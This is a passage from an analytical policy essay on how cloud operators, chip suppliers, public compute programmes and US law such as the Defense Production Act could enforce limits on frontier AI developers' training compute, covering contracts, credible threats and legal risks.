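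Next, it would add up the chip-hours on all of Alder's accounts. Operators already record chip-hours for billing, and customers can hardly falsify those records. At the chip speed and 40% utilisation assumed earlier, Alder's share comes to about 486 million chip-hours. At full utilisation it would be 194 million, so the operator would have to measure utilisation or agree on a figure with Alder.

The operator would then compare the running total with the share. Ansari describes a proposal for operators to issue warnings at fixed fractions of a threshold, based only on chip-hours. If Alder ran 100,000 chips on capabilities work around the clock, it would use 2.4 million chip-hours a day. An operator that warned customers at 80% of their share would contact Alder after 162 days, about 40 days before Alder reached its full share. In that time Alder could slow down or dispute the figures.

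If Alder carried on, the operator could refuse it new clusters, take back some of its chips, stop a particular job or charge a penalty. As a last resort, it could suspend the account. Heim and colleagues consider this highly feasible, since operators control both the machines and the software that gives customers access to them, and they already suspend customers for other reasons. But suspension could also cut off the people who use Alder's products, so taking back only the training cluster would do less damage.

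Governments have adopted parts of this approach, mainly for foreign customers. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 called for American operators to identify foreign customers and report any that trained highly capable models. It also set a reporting threshold for clusters at 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 100,000 of the chips in the example. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend the checks to American customers. A California bill, SB 1047, would have required operators to identify customers who rented enough compute to train a very large model, and to be able to shut down their machines. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, and President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

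The November 2026 export rule revived customer checks for data centres abroad, but it doesn't require operators to track how much training American developers do.

### What an operator can tell without reading customer data

Heim and colleagues interviewed six cloud companies and studied their privacy policies to find out what operators know about their customers' work.

| Information | What it can show | How a developer could mislead the operator |
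|---|---|---|
| Names, payment details, internet addresses | Who is renting | False details or front companies |
| Type and number of chips, hours rented | The most compute the customer could have used | Very difficult |
| Power use and traffic between machines | Whether a job looks like training or inference | Disguise the job, probably at a cost in speed |
| How busy the processors and their memory are | The same, and how many operations the chips performed | Disguise the job, probably at a cost in speed |
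| Code and training data | What the job actually does | Operators normally cannot inspect these |

A large pretraining run is fairly easy to recognise. It keeps tens of thousands of chips steadily busy for weeks, and the machines exchange data in regular patterns. Little traffic goes to the outside internet, whereas serving customers involves a constant flow of it.

Researchers have trained software to recognise jobs from this kind of information. On a public dataset of more than 3,000 jobs from an MIT computing centre, one system reached 95% accuracy across ten types of AI model. The task would be harder in real data centres, because they run more varied jobs on more varied hardware, and the developers would not be cooperating. Even a 5% error rate could be too high if a mistake meant suspending a company that had done nothing wrong.

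The operator's task is hardest when the limit covers all capabilities compute. A developer that uses a finished model to write training data is running inference, which may look much like serving customers from the outside. Small experiments are harder to recognise than one very large run. An operator also cannot tell which model a customer is running, what data it contains or whether a job is a safety test. Heim and colleagues hope that secure hardware will eventually let customers prove such facts without revealing their code, but the technology still needs development.

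The operator can avoid some of these problems by looking only at total chip-hours. If Alder's total is less than its share, Alder has complied, whatever it used the chips for. In the first half of 2026, at least 66% of Anthropic's compute spending went to training, research and internal use, according to figures from Tom's Hardware. If spending tracks compute, the total would have been at most about one and a half times the compute used for this work. But an operator would learn little from the total about a developer that moved most of its compute to serving customers, as several pacing proposals ask developers to do.

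### A developer with several clouds

An operator sees only the chips it rents out. Suppose Alder rents chips from three operators and uses 30 units of capabilities compute at each. It uses 90 units in all, over its share of 70, but each operator sees only 30 and has no reason to send a warning. Anthropic's main operators already include Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX and the smaller cloud companies Nscale and Lambda.

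Someone therefore has to add up the figures. The operators could all count compute in the same way and send their figures to an independent auditor, who could tell them when the combined total passed the limit. Sending the figures to each other would be worse, because Google and Microsoft would learn how much compute their rival Anthropic was using, and the antitrust risk would increase. Alternatively, Alder could divide its 70 units among the three operators in advance, giving each its own limit to enforce. The operators would then not need to exchange figures, but this would work only if Alder declared all its operators.

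Developers are also increasingly able to split one training run across many sites, so even a very large run may not appear as a large cluster at any single operator.

### Who runs the frontier developers' data centres

The table shows where the five leading developers got their capacity in late 2026. It builds on Epoch AI's earlier account. The OpenAI and Meta entries list their main known operators, not every contract.

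| Developer | Belongs to a company with its own large data centres? | Outside operators | Investors among them | Rivals among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave | Microsoft | Microsoft |
| Anthropic | No | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX, Nscale, Lambda | Amazon, Google, Microsoft | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | SpaceX, which rents to Google | None known | SpaceX |
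| Meta | Yes | Google, CoreWeave | None known | Google |
| xAI | Yes, SpaceX | None known | | |

Cloud operators thus have the most leverage over OpenAI and Anthropic. Google and Meta could lose some rented capacity but would keep their own, and xAI has no known outside operator. Heim and colleagues say that a company should not escape oversight by describing its use of computing capacity as internal. Under a voluntary limit, however, Google's cloud business would have to restrict Google's own researchers. If it restricted only Anthropic, it would give Google an advantage over a competitor.

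Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026) reports that Anthropic warns of this conflict in its prospectus, saying that the cloud companies could favour their own models. These companies also sell Anthropic's models to their customers, and these sales made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. An operator could therefore punish Anthropic by no longer selling its models, even if it left the training chips alone, though the operator would lose its fees on those sales.

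Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic, but neither could use its shares to make Anthropic accept a limit on training compute. Amazon has an economic stake of roughly 9%. According to Mint's *Explained*, that stake may not exceed 12%, and Amazon has no votes and no seat on the board. Google's shares carry no votes either, according to thezvi.

Amazon's financing may even encourage Anthropic to add computing capacity. Amazon has agreed to provide up to $15 billion, in $5 billion instalments that depend on Anthropic reaching capacity milestones. An operator that rewards a customer for adding capacity would have to change its own incentives before it could credibly enforce a limit. The same instalments could in principle depend on Anthropic staying within its share.

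### What long-term contracts let an operator refuse

Heim and colleagues show that an operator has the technical means to suspend a developer, but whether it is allowed to depends on the contract. Anthropic's prospectus of 26 October 2026 is the most detailed public account of such contracts. An amendment of 10 November put the company's total commitments at about $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026).

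| Supplier | Amount and end date | Reported ways to end the contract early |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | At least $110 billion, to April 2036 | Anthropic can leave if Amazon commits a serious breach and does not correct it |
| Google | At least $114.5 billion, to July 2033 | Anthropic can leave if Google commits a serious breach and does not correct it |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion, to May 2033 | Anthropic can leave after an uncorrected serious breach, or give up capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver |
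| Lambda | About $41.3 billion, into 2034 | Either side can end most of it if Lambda does not secure the site in time; Anthropic can also leave after a serious breach or missed delivery |
| Broadcom (leased chips) | About $161.2 billion in rent, five-year leases | Neither side can cancel unless there is a default |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion, into 2029 | Either side can cancel on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |

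The reported terms mostly concern when Anthropic may leave. None lets an operator reduce supply because a developer has trained too much. The full contracts may let operators suspend service, for example for illegal use or a security threat, but exceeding a council's recommendation is neither.

If Amazon suspended Anthropic's service without a right to do so, it could be in serious breach of contract. Anthropic might then be free to leave without paying the rest of the $110 billion minimum. The long contracts that secure Amazon's revenue therefore also protect Anthropic against such a suspension.

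The minimum payments weaken a voluntary limit in another way, because Anthropic saves no money by leaving chips idle. It could still comply by using the chips to serve customers instead of to train models, if customers wanted the extra service.

An operator has more freedom to set conditions when a developer asks for additional capacity. Anthropic and SpaceX signed several new agreements and amendments between May and October 2026, and each time SpaceX could have asked Anthropic to accept a limit on training. Amazon could do the same before 2036 if Anthropic wants more chips than the current contract promises. A condition on new capacity could also cover the chips Anthropic already rents, if Anthropic needed the new ones enough to agree.

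SpaceX has the clearest right to withdraw. According to its May prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026), either party could end the agreements on 90 days' notice. Under the later terms, the periods in which neither side can cancel end in January and March 2027. If SpaceX gave notice at the end of January, Anthropic would keep the capacity until about the start of May.

Ninety days' notice is long enough to finish a large training run. The 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP run from the first section takes 90 days on 100,000 chips, so Anthropic could start such a run on the day it received notice and finish as the notice period ended. SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, whose whole capacity Anthropic rents, has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. If they performed like those in the example, the run would take about 41 days. The threat of withdrawal would be a stronger deterrent if the contract allowed SpaceX to suspend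 training immediately after a proven breach.

Losing SpaceX as a compute supplier would hurt Anthropic badly. Once SpaceX is delivering all the agreed capacity, Anthropic will pay it about $3.1 billion a month, or $37 billion a year. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest compute deals will cost about $103 billion a year, so SpaceX would account for more than a third of that spending.

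Withdrawing the service would hurt SpaceX too. A single customer, which Bloomberg's source identified as Anthropic, provided 34.5% of its revenue in the third quarter. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts the share from renting compute to those two customers at more than half. But chips were scarce in late 2026, so SpaceX could probably have found other tenants or used the chips to train its own models. Those alternatives make its threat more believable than one from an operator with empty data centres, but they also give Anthropic reason to doubt SpaceX's motives.

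SpaceX may already have a form of conditional supply. NDTV's *Musk Once Slammed Anthropic As A Threat to Civilisation* (2026) reported that SpaceX could reclaim the capacity if Anthropic's Claude model "engages in actions that harm humanity". The contract wording is not public, and the passage Willison quotes from SpaceX's prospectus mentions only the right to give notice. If the clause exists, it does not address training compute, and a limit set in chip-hours would be much easier to apply because Musk and Anthropic could easily disagree about what harms humanity.

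Anthropic is moving towards leasing chips directly, which will make it less dependent on ordinary cloud services. The Broadcom leases alone are worth more than its minimum commitment to Google or Amazon. The companies that run the data centres for these chips could still measure or cut off their electricity, but might not have a cloud operator's detailed records of each job. As developers lease more chips directly, they become harder to control, much like companies that have bought their chips outright.

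### Compute that governments own or pay for

Governments also supply compute, mainly to researchers and smaller companies. Heim and colleagues note that such programmes can guide how AI develops. A government can attach conditions to an award without passing a law that applies to every developer. But the programmes are small by frontier standards.

| Programme | Size | How users get time | Main conditions |
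|---|---|---|---|
| US National AI Research Resource, a pilot since January 2024 | Time on several government supercomputers, plus donations that included $24 million of Nvidia cloud computing and $20 million of Microsoft credits | Reviewed proposals | US-based research and teaching, mainly open work |
| UK AI Research Resource | Isambard-AI in Bristol has 5,448 Nvidia chips; Dawn in Cambridge has about 1,000 Intel chips | Applications to publicly run calls | UK-based projects, for a fixed number of hours |
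| EuroHPC, the European supercomputing partnership | Several machines; the largest, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips | Reviewed proposals, with quicker routes for small companies | Users from participating countries, who must report on their results |
| IndiaAI Mission | More than 38,000 chips by late 2025, spread over many providers | Applications for approved projects | Indian users; the government pays up to 40% of the cost |

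The Indian programme is different because private companies own most of the chips and the government subsidises their use. It resembles the Marshall Plan more than a national supercomputer, since the government's leverage comes from money it can withhold. An Indian developer that lost the subsidy could still rent the same chips at full price.

Even when a government owns a supercomputer, it may not control all of its computing time. EuroHPC paid for half of JUPITER and German governments paid for the rest, and they divide the computing time the same way. If EuroHPC attached a limit to its own awards, Germany could still apply different terms to its half.

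A single frontier cluster is far larger than any of these machines. Colossus 1 has about nine times as many chips as JUPITER and 40 times as many as Isambard-AI. If every chip performed like those in the earlier example, the 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP run would occupy all of JUPITER for just over a year, or all of Isambard-AI for four and a half years. No public programme would give one company a whole machine for that long. The American donations are smaller still, since $44 million would pay for only about ten hours at the full monthly rate Anthropic pays SpaceX.

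OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI therefore have little reason to accept a training limit in return for public compute, but universities, start-ups and national AI companies have more. In 2025 the Indian government selected the start-up Sarvam to build a national language model and promised it 4,096 H100s for six months. At 40% utilisation, those chips would supply about 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, less than a tenth of the 90-day run but several times what DeepSeek-V3 needed. A government could ask a developer of this size to record its compute use and stay within a set share, which would at least test the method on real companies.

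Public owners could gain more influence if they build larger machines. Britain plans to expand its public AI computing resource twentyfold by 2030, and the European Union wants "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. One gigafactory could complete the 90-day run on schedule. But the EU expects private companies to help pay for them, and those companies will want a say in who may use the chips and for what.

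## Whether control of supply can replace legal authority

An operator that can suspend a developer's account may still choose not to, or a court may stop it. The claim that control of supply could do the work of a law rests on five premises:

1. Developers cannot do without chips or cloud capacity.
2. The holder controls enough of the supply that a developer could not easily replace what it lost.
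3. The holder can tell when a developer exceeds its limit.
4. The holder would carry out its threat.
5. The holder may do so lawfully, and developers and the public would accept it.

The first premise is true for now, because nobody knows how to train a frontier model without very many chips. The second is true of a few manufacturers but of no single chip designer or cloud operator, even though, as Barnett notes, most AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres. The third is true of very large training runs on rented chips, but much less true of small experiments or of chips that a developer owns.

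The last two premises depend on the holder's motives and on the law, and both are open to serious doubt.

### The cost of refusing a large customer

The table compares what four holders would put at risk. Nvidia's figure assumes that its top four or five customers still provide half of its data-centre revenue, which was $89 billion in the three months to July 2026. Amazon's figure spreads Anthropic's minimum payments evenly over the rest of the contract.

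| Holder | Customer refused | Revenue at risk | Other costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | One of its largest buyers | $9–11 billion a quarter | The buyer may move to other chips for good |
| SpaceX | Anthropic | $3.1 billion a month at full delivery | Other tenants may trust it less |
| Amazon | Anthropic | About $12 billion a year | Lost fees on Anthropic's models; its stake of about 9% loses value |
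| US government | Any American developer | No sales | Falling share prices and lost votes |

These are upper limits on the lost sales. While chips are scarce, Nvidia could sell a refused customer's order to the next buyer waiting, and SpaceX could find other tenants. If SpaceX re-let 80% of the capacity at the same price, refusing Anthropic would cost it about $620 million a month. A shortage therefore makes refusal cheaper for the supplier and more harmful to the developer. In a glut, the supplier would lose most of the revenue and the developer could easily find another supplier.

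Nvidia's largest buyers are mostly cloud companies that serve thousands of customers, so it can hardly punish a developer that rents its chips without also punishing the cloud company that supplies them.

A government loses no sales by limiting chip supply, but it has to worry about the economy. In November 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over a personal scandal. The company's shares fell by roughly 30% and pulled down the wider market, according to Hindustan Times' *The Frantic White House Push to Get Jensen Huang Back*. The White House lobbied heavily for his return, and when the board reinstated him later that month, the S&P 500 index of large American companies rose 4.7% in a day. A limit that cut Nvidia's expected sales could frighten investors similarly. After working so hard to reverse the fall in November, the administration would be reluctant to risk another.

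### Why a costly threat may not be believed

Suppose Alder's supplier learns after a training run that Alder exceeded its share. Refusing to supply Alder will not undo the run. The supplier gains from refusing only if this prevents later breaches, by Alder or others, that would harm it more than losing Alder's business. Otherwise, Alder can work out in advance that the supplier would not gain from refusing, and ignore the threat.

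Most suppliers fail this test because they lose no money from a breach, and a developer that trains more also buys more from them. A supplier that cut off a developer would bear all of the lost revenue, though the harm from a faster race is shared by everyone. In the earlier repeated game, if developers thought the supplier had only a one-in-four chance of acting, its threat would lower the patience needed for restraint from 84% to 80%, instead of to 71%.

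A supplier that competes with its customer has the opposite problem. SpaceX owns xAI, so it might gain from slowing Anthropic down, and Anthropic would readily believe a threat to cut off its supply. But a threat deters only if the supplier would carry it out after a breach and not otherwise. If Anthropic expected to lose its chips whether or not it kept to the limit, it would have no reason to comply.

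### Making the threat believable

One remedy is to make the penalty small and automatic. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling observed that someone who divides a large threat into a series of smaller ones can punish the first few violations to show that later ones will be punished too. A cloud contract could require the provider to withhold two chip-hours the next month for every chip-hour a developer used above its share. Cutting 2% of Anthropic's capacity at SpaceX for a month would put about $62 million of revenue at risk, compared with $3.1 billion for a full suspension, so SpaceX would have much less reason to back down.

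Small cuts also make mistakes less harmful, which matters because compute accounts may be wrong by several percent. But a developer that expects to gain a permanent lead this month has little reason to fear a penalty next month. Automatic cuts could therefore limit ordinary overuse without stopping a deliberate attempt to gain such a lead.

Suppliers could also act together. An operator that cuts off Alder alone may lose the business to a competitor, so each would prefer that another do it. Lenders address a similar problem with cross-default clauses, which let one lender demand repayment when the borrower defaults on a loan from another. If cloud operators put such a clause in their contracts, a proven breach with one would count as a breach with all of them. But an operator that didn't join could still take the customer the others refused, and the suppliers would need legal protection for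 acting jointly.

The third remedy is to take the decision away from the operator. The contract could name an independent auditor and require the operator to make the cut within a set period, such as ten days, of the auditor's finding. The operator could also deposit money that it would forfeit if it failed to act. If it could re-let 80% of the withdrawn chips, the 2% cut would cost it about $12 million, so a $20 million deposit would make acting cheaper than refusing. For a month's full suspension, the deposit would have to exceed $620 million, so this remedy works best with small cuts. Leaving the decision to an auditor would also reassure Anthropic that Google or Microsoft was not using the limit to hold back a rival.

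The operator and the developer might still agree to drop the clause when it became inconvenient. Other developers could prevent this if the contract gave them the right to enforce the clause, but the contract would then look more like an agreement among competitors.

### When the holder opposes the limit

These remedies help a supplier that wants to enforce a limit but finds it expensive. They don't help when whoever controls the supply opposes the limit itself, as the US administration did in the autumn of 2026. Infosecurity Magazine reported that President Trump resisted calls for new safety rules and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* reports that Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, argued at the UN Security Council on 23 September against new international governance structures that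 could constrain innovation.

The administration's dislike of a limit does not make it illegal for a private supplier to enforce it. But suppliers depend on the government for export licences and defence contracts, and the Huang affair showed how hard the government can press them. Nvidia's board rejected Huang's offer to return, then took him back only days later. Trump said the board "decided to do what we wanted them to do", according to WFTV's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*.

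The pressure may have included a legal threat. Attack of the Fanboy's *Did the Pentagon consider using the Defense Production Act* relays a *Washington Post* report that Pentagon leaders discussed using that law as leverage. An unnamed administration official said they could have forced Nvidia to shift more of its production to military projects. A Pentagon official denied the conversations took place, and a person familiar with the board's thinking said it had not felt threatened. Even so, a supplier planning to refuse an American developer would have to consider that officials might use the law as leverage against it.

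The government could also directly override a supplier's refusal to serve a developer. Under the Defense Production Act, it can give a defence contract a priority rating, which the contractor passes on to its own suppliers. If a developer needed chips for a rated contract, a supplier that had cut it off might have to serve it again, at least for that work.

The administration's position might change after a serious accident. The task force that Trump set up on 4 October was due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by about the start of February 2027, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). But a limit that depends on the largest holder's goodwill can end if that holder changes its mind.

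### What the government could already order

The argument from supply assumes that nobody has legal authority to impose a limit, which is only partly true in the United States. Title I of the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 to organise industry for the Korean War, gives the President two powers over companies.

The first power is to put defence orders ahead of all others. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls this the act's workhorse, which the government regularly uses to buy software and other goods. The second is to allocate "materials, services, and facilities" and to require companies to accept contracts. According to the statutory text on GovInfo, the President may allocate them "in such manner, upon such conditions, and to such extent" as he considers necessary for the national defence. During the Korean War,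 the government used the allocation power to ration metals such as aluminium and copper between military and civilian production.

The Commerce Department's regulation in the eCFR, the official online code of federal rules, provides for three kinds of allocation order. A set-aside requires a company to reserve capacity for defence orders. A directive can require it to stop producing something, stop using a facility or use the facility for another purpose. An allotment sets the maximum quantity of a material, service or facility that may go to a specific use. An allotment of 70 units of training compute to Alder would be almost the same as a share as the term is used here, but Alder would have to obey it.

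| Measure | Legal position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Put the government's own orders for chips or cloud capacity first | Well established |
| Reserve data-centre capacity for defence work | Probably lawful if there is a real defence need |
| Make developers report large training runs | Done under another title in 2023; disputed, and since revoked |
| Give each developer a maximum amount of training compute | The words may allow it; untested and open to strong objections |
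| Order a developer to stop a training run | The same |
| Seize chips or data centres | Needs Congress |
| Create permanent training permits, with an agency that can compel audits | Needs Congress |

The original Defense Production Act let the government requisition property, but Congress allowed that title to expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. In 1952, the Supreme Court ruled in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* that President Truman could not seize the steel mills to prevent a strike without authority from Congress. AI Futures Project thinks that an agency with the power to compel audits might also need a new law.

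A Title I order would give a supplier legal protection that it would lack if it acted on its own. The act shields a company from claims for damages when it breaks a contract to comply with an order. If the government told Amazon to reduce Anthropic's capacity, Anthropic could challenge the order but could not recover damages from Amazon for obeying it.

### The broad reading and the narrow one

Supporters of a broad reading can point to the act's wording, which contains few limits. Rozenshtein thinks the act's broad allocation language arguably favours the government in its dispute with Anthropic, though that dispute was about the terms on which the Pentagon could use a model. *A DPA for the 21st Century*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the act's application to AI "can be substantial".

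The executive branch has also been willing to read the Defense Production Act broadly. In March 2026 the Department of Energy ordered the oil company Sable Offshore to resume pumping in California, overriding state regulators who had kept its pipeline closed after a spill. Days earlier, the Justice Department had issued a supporting legal opinion (Dodge and Tucker, 2026, *Trump Wields Defense Production Act to Promote Fossil Fuels*). But the order was meant to increase production, whereas a cap on AI training would limit it.

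Opponents would argue that the Defense Production Act exists to get the military what it needs, so the President may use it to divert chips from training to the armed forces, but not to keep chips idle because training is dangerous. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, points out that earlier presidents used the act for tangible supply and production crises. It argues that the act did not authorise certain provisions of President Biden's 2023 order on AI.

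Opponents could also invoke the major questions doctrine, under which courts want clear wording from Congress before accepting that it gave the executive a power of great economic or political importance. Rozenshtein notes that the Supreme Court had recently used it to strike down most of Trump's emergency tariffs. He cites the former military judge James Baker, who found that governments have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War. A court would probably ask why a power so little used for seventy years should now govern an entire industry.

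The act also bars the President from using Title I to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market without making two findings. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the President must find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to the national defence, and that defence needs cannot be met any other way without significant disruption and hardship in the civilian market. The first finding would be easy to make for advanced chips, but the second would be harder because a limit on training is not a response to a shortage of chips in the armed forces.

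The government might answer that the restriction mentions only materials, while the allocation power also covers services and facilities. On that reading, it could regulate how five developers use their data centres without controlling the distribution of chips. The argument is clever, but an already sceptical judge could easily see it as a way around Congress.

The government could almost certainly obtain compute for its own use. It could perhaps also impose a short limit on training during an emergency clearly linked to defence, such as AI attacks on the power grid. A lasting cap on commercial training would be much harder to defend.

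The power may also be unavailable when it is needed. Title I lapsed for several weeks in the autumn of 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) says that it was due to expire again, along with most of the act, on 30 September 2026. Reuters' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining* reports that Trump invoked the act's funding powers on 22 October 2026, so the administration evidently considered them still in force. A stopgap law signed in September had extended various expiring programmes until 11 December. If the act was among them, its main powers would need another extension after that date.

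A bill to renew the act until 2031 would let the President use Title I only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. The House Financial Services Committee approved it by 41 votes to 0 in April. According to its text on GovInfo, the bill would also limit control of civilian distribution to one year, with one extension of up to 180 days. A compute limit under these terms would last at most about 18 months.

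### Pressing developers through their suppliers

An administration that wanted a limit but doubted its authority might pressure suppliers informally. It could tell Nvidia that it wanted fewer deliveries to Alder, and mention Nvidia's export licences in the same conversation. The Supreme Court has limited this kind of pressure in cases about speech.

*Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963) concerned an advisory commission that Rhode Island had created to warn the public about books that might corrupt the young. The commission sent distributors lists of objectionable books, thanked them in advance for their cooperation and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. Police officers then visited the distributors to ask what they had done about the lists. One distributor stopped filling orders and collected unsold copies from shops. The court held that the state was running an unconstitutional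 system of censorship, even though the commission had no formal power to ban anything and the distributors were in theory free to ignore it.

The US Supreme Court applied the same principle to financial services in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). The association, which campaigns for gun rights, said that New York's financial regulator had pressed insurers and banks to drop it, and had offered to overlook one insurer's unrelated violations if that insurer stopped insuring gun groups. The court unanimously held that these allegations, if true, described a violation of the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Officials may criticise an organisation and try to persuade companies to avoid it, but they may not threaten those companies to punish the organisation for its views.

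A government-backed council that sent chip suppliers a list of developers over their limit would resemble the Rhode Island commission. The comparison's success in court would depend on whether training a model counts as speech, which Rozenshtein describes as unsettled. A cap on the number of operations applies regardless of what a model says, so a developer would have a fairly weak case against it. The case would be much stronger if officials had applied the cap only after the developer criticised them or refused to change how its models behave.

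The developer would also have to prove that officials caused the supplier's decision. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to official pressure on social media companies because the plaintiffs had not shown that the pressure, rather than the companies' own policies, caused their harm. A supplier with a published compute policy could say that it had followed that policy.

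A related rule, the doctrine of unconstitutional conditions, covers benefits that a government hands out itself. The government may not require people to give up a constitutional right in return for a benefit, even one it was free to withhold. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court ruled that the government could not require groups to adopt a policy against prostitution as a condition of receiving money to fight AIDS. The Court distinguished conditions on how a group spends a grant from conditions that control what the group says outside the funded programme.

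A government that owns a supercomputer could therefore limit the training done on that machine with little legal risk. If it also required users to limit their training elsewhere, a court might examine that condition more closely, but the doctrine would apply only if a constitutional right was at stake. The doctrine would more clearly forbid requiring a developer to endorse the government's views on AI in return for computing time.

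### Claims against a private supplier

The First Amendment does not restrict a private company that acts on its own, so Amazon could adopt a council's limit as its own policy without raising a constitutional question. Its legal risks would come from contract and competition law.

If an operator suspended a developer whose existing contract had no compute limit, the developer could claim damages and ask a judge to order the operator to restore the service while the case continued. The developer could also sue the council, since many American states allow a claim against an outsider who improperly persuades one party to break a contract. The council would have to show that its purpose and methods were legitimate.

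A new contract can avoid most of this by stating the limit and the consequences of exceeding it. American courts generally refuse to enforce a payment whose only purpose is to punish a breach, so a clause that reduced the customer's capacity and its bill together would be safer than one that imposed a large fine.

Competition law treats joint action by suppliers most severely. In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. Federal Trade Commission* (1941), clothing makers had agreed not to sell to shops that stocked copies of their designs. Their guild inspected shops, ran its own tribunal and fined members that broke the rules. The Supreme Court held that the boycott was unlawful and would have been even if copying designs were itself illegal. Chip suppliers that jointly refused to sell to developers that exceeded a compute limit would be running a similar scheme, and a good purpose would not make it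 lawful. They would need an exemption or an agreement under section 708.

A supplier acting alone has more freedom to refuse customers, unless it is a monopolist. In *Otter Tail Power v. United States* (1973), the Supreme Court found that an electricity company had illegally protected its monopoly by refusing to supply or carry power to towns that wanted to replace it with their own systems. Anthropic might make a similar complaint if Google cut off Anthropic's access to its chips while Google's own researchers kept training models without limits. But Google has no monopoly on computing capacity, and the Court has since become more reluctant to make companies deal with their rivals. Nvidia is closer to a monopoly, though it competes less directly with AI developers.

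Fair procedure can help a supplier's defence. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange had told its members to cut their direct telephone lines to two Texas securities firms and would not explain why. The Supreme Court held that this violated antitrust law because the exchange had given the firms no notice and no chance to reply. In 1985 the court said that a refusal is not illegal merely because there was no hearing, but a supplier that heard the developer before refusing it would still look more reasonable to a judge.

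### Europe and China

The European Union has more authority than the United States but fewer chips. Its AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a thirtieth of the compute in the first section's 90-day run. The European Commission can require the developer of such a model to reduce the risks, restrict the model's sale in Europe, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue. The Commission cannot limit the total compute that developers use, and most of their training takes place outside Europe. The EU's Data Act also weakens cloud operators' hold over their customers by requiring operators to help customers switch providers and, from January 2027, banning charges for switching.

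In China the difference between advice and an order is much smaller. In September 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that the internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying one of Nvidia's chips. A Chinese company would have little chance of successfully challenging such guidance in court. The government also influences state-owned cloud operators, and public AI services need its approval, so it could probably enforce a compute limit without passing a new law. This shows that informal control can work where the state already holds great formal power, but not that it can replace that power.

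### Speed and fairness

The main argument for informal leverage is speed. AI may advance considerably in the months that a bill spends in Congress. A committee voted unanimously to renew the Defense Production Act, but four months later nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate. A supplier could change the terms for new capacity in its next round of contracts. Statutes also tend to stay in force after the estimates behind them are out of date, whereas a supplier could change its terms back, which is useful when nobody knows the right level for a limit.

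A credible threat can work even faster. On Tuesday 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that he might invoke the Defense Production Act unless, by that Friday, it accepted the Pentagon's terms for using its models. Rozenshtein observes that Hegseth did not need to win in court as long as the threat changed the company's behaviour.

The same episode is the strongest evidence against this kind of power, because leverage that could make a developer train more slowly can also make it remove safeguards. Hegseth wanted Anthropic to drop contract terms that ruled out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. When it refused, he declared it a "supply chain risk", according to *Legal Analysis of the February 27, 2026 Supply Chain Risk Designation* (2026), an unsigned compilation of legal research. The government was treating the same company both as a danger to its supply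 chain and as so essential that the law might have to compel its help.

Anthropic could at least have challenged a formal order. Rozenshtein expected the company to comply under protest and ask for a restraining order, which courts can sometimes grant within days. If an official instead calls a supplier, and the supplier quietly delays a developer's chips, the developer may not know whom to sue.

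Governments can also use formal powers to favour their friends. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, argues that administrations of both parties have used the act to subsidise favoured industries. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) describes several awards in the weeks before the November elections, including $42 million for a gas pipeline backed by a Republican congressman in a close race in New York, and up to $50 million for power lines in Virginia, which officials announced alongside another Republican facing a challenge. The timing doesn't prove that officials chose the projects to win votes. But reporters could trace the money because Congress had appropriated it and the government had announced each award. A private supplier's decision to serve one developer before another would leave no such record.

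AI Futures Project says one advantage of compute limits is that a government cannot easily use them against a single company. This is largely true when everyone must meet the same percentage. It is less true when companies are allotted shares, because whoever picks the base year or grants an exemption decides which company gains. It is least true when suppliers enforce the limits, because each supplier acts against one customer at a time and may have its own reasons for choosing that customer.

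Neither a council of experts nor Nvidia's management answers to voters, yet they would be deciding on a limit on training that could delay new medicines as well as new dangers. Suppliers already decide who gets scarce chips, but they do so to make money, and customers can usually outbid each other. A developer at its limit could not get more compute by offering more money, so it could reasonably expect a better justification than a supplier's commercial judgement.

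A council could answer some of these objections by adopting safeguards from public law. It could publish the limit and the penalties in advance, apply the same penalty to the same breach, show the developer the evidence and let an independent arbitrator hear appeals. The arrangement could lapse after a year unless the council renewed it. These safeguards would reduce the speed that makes informal leverage attractive, though perhaps not by much. If supply continued during a two-week appeal, a developer could complete about 16% of the 90-day run before the cut took effect.
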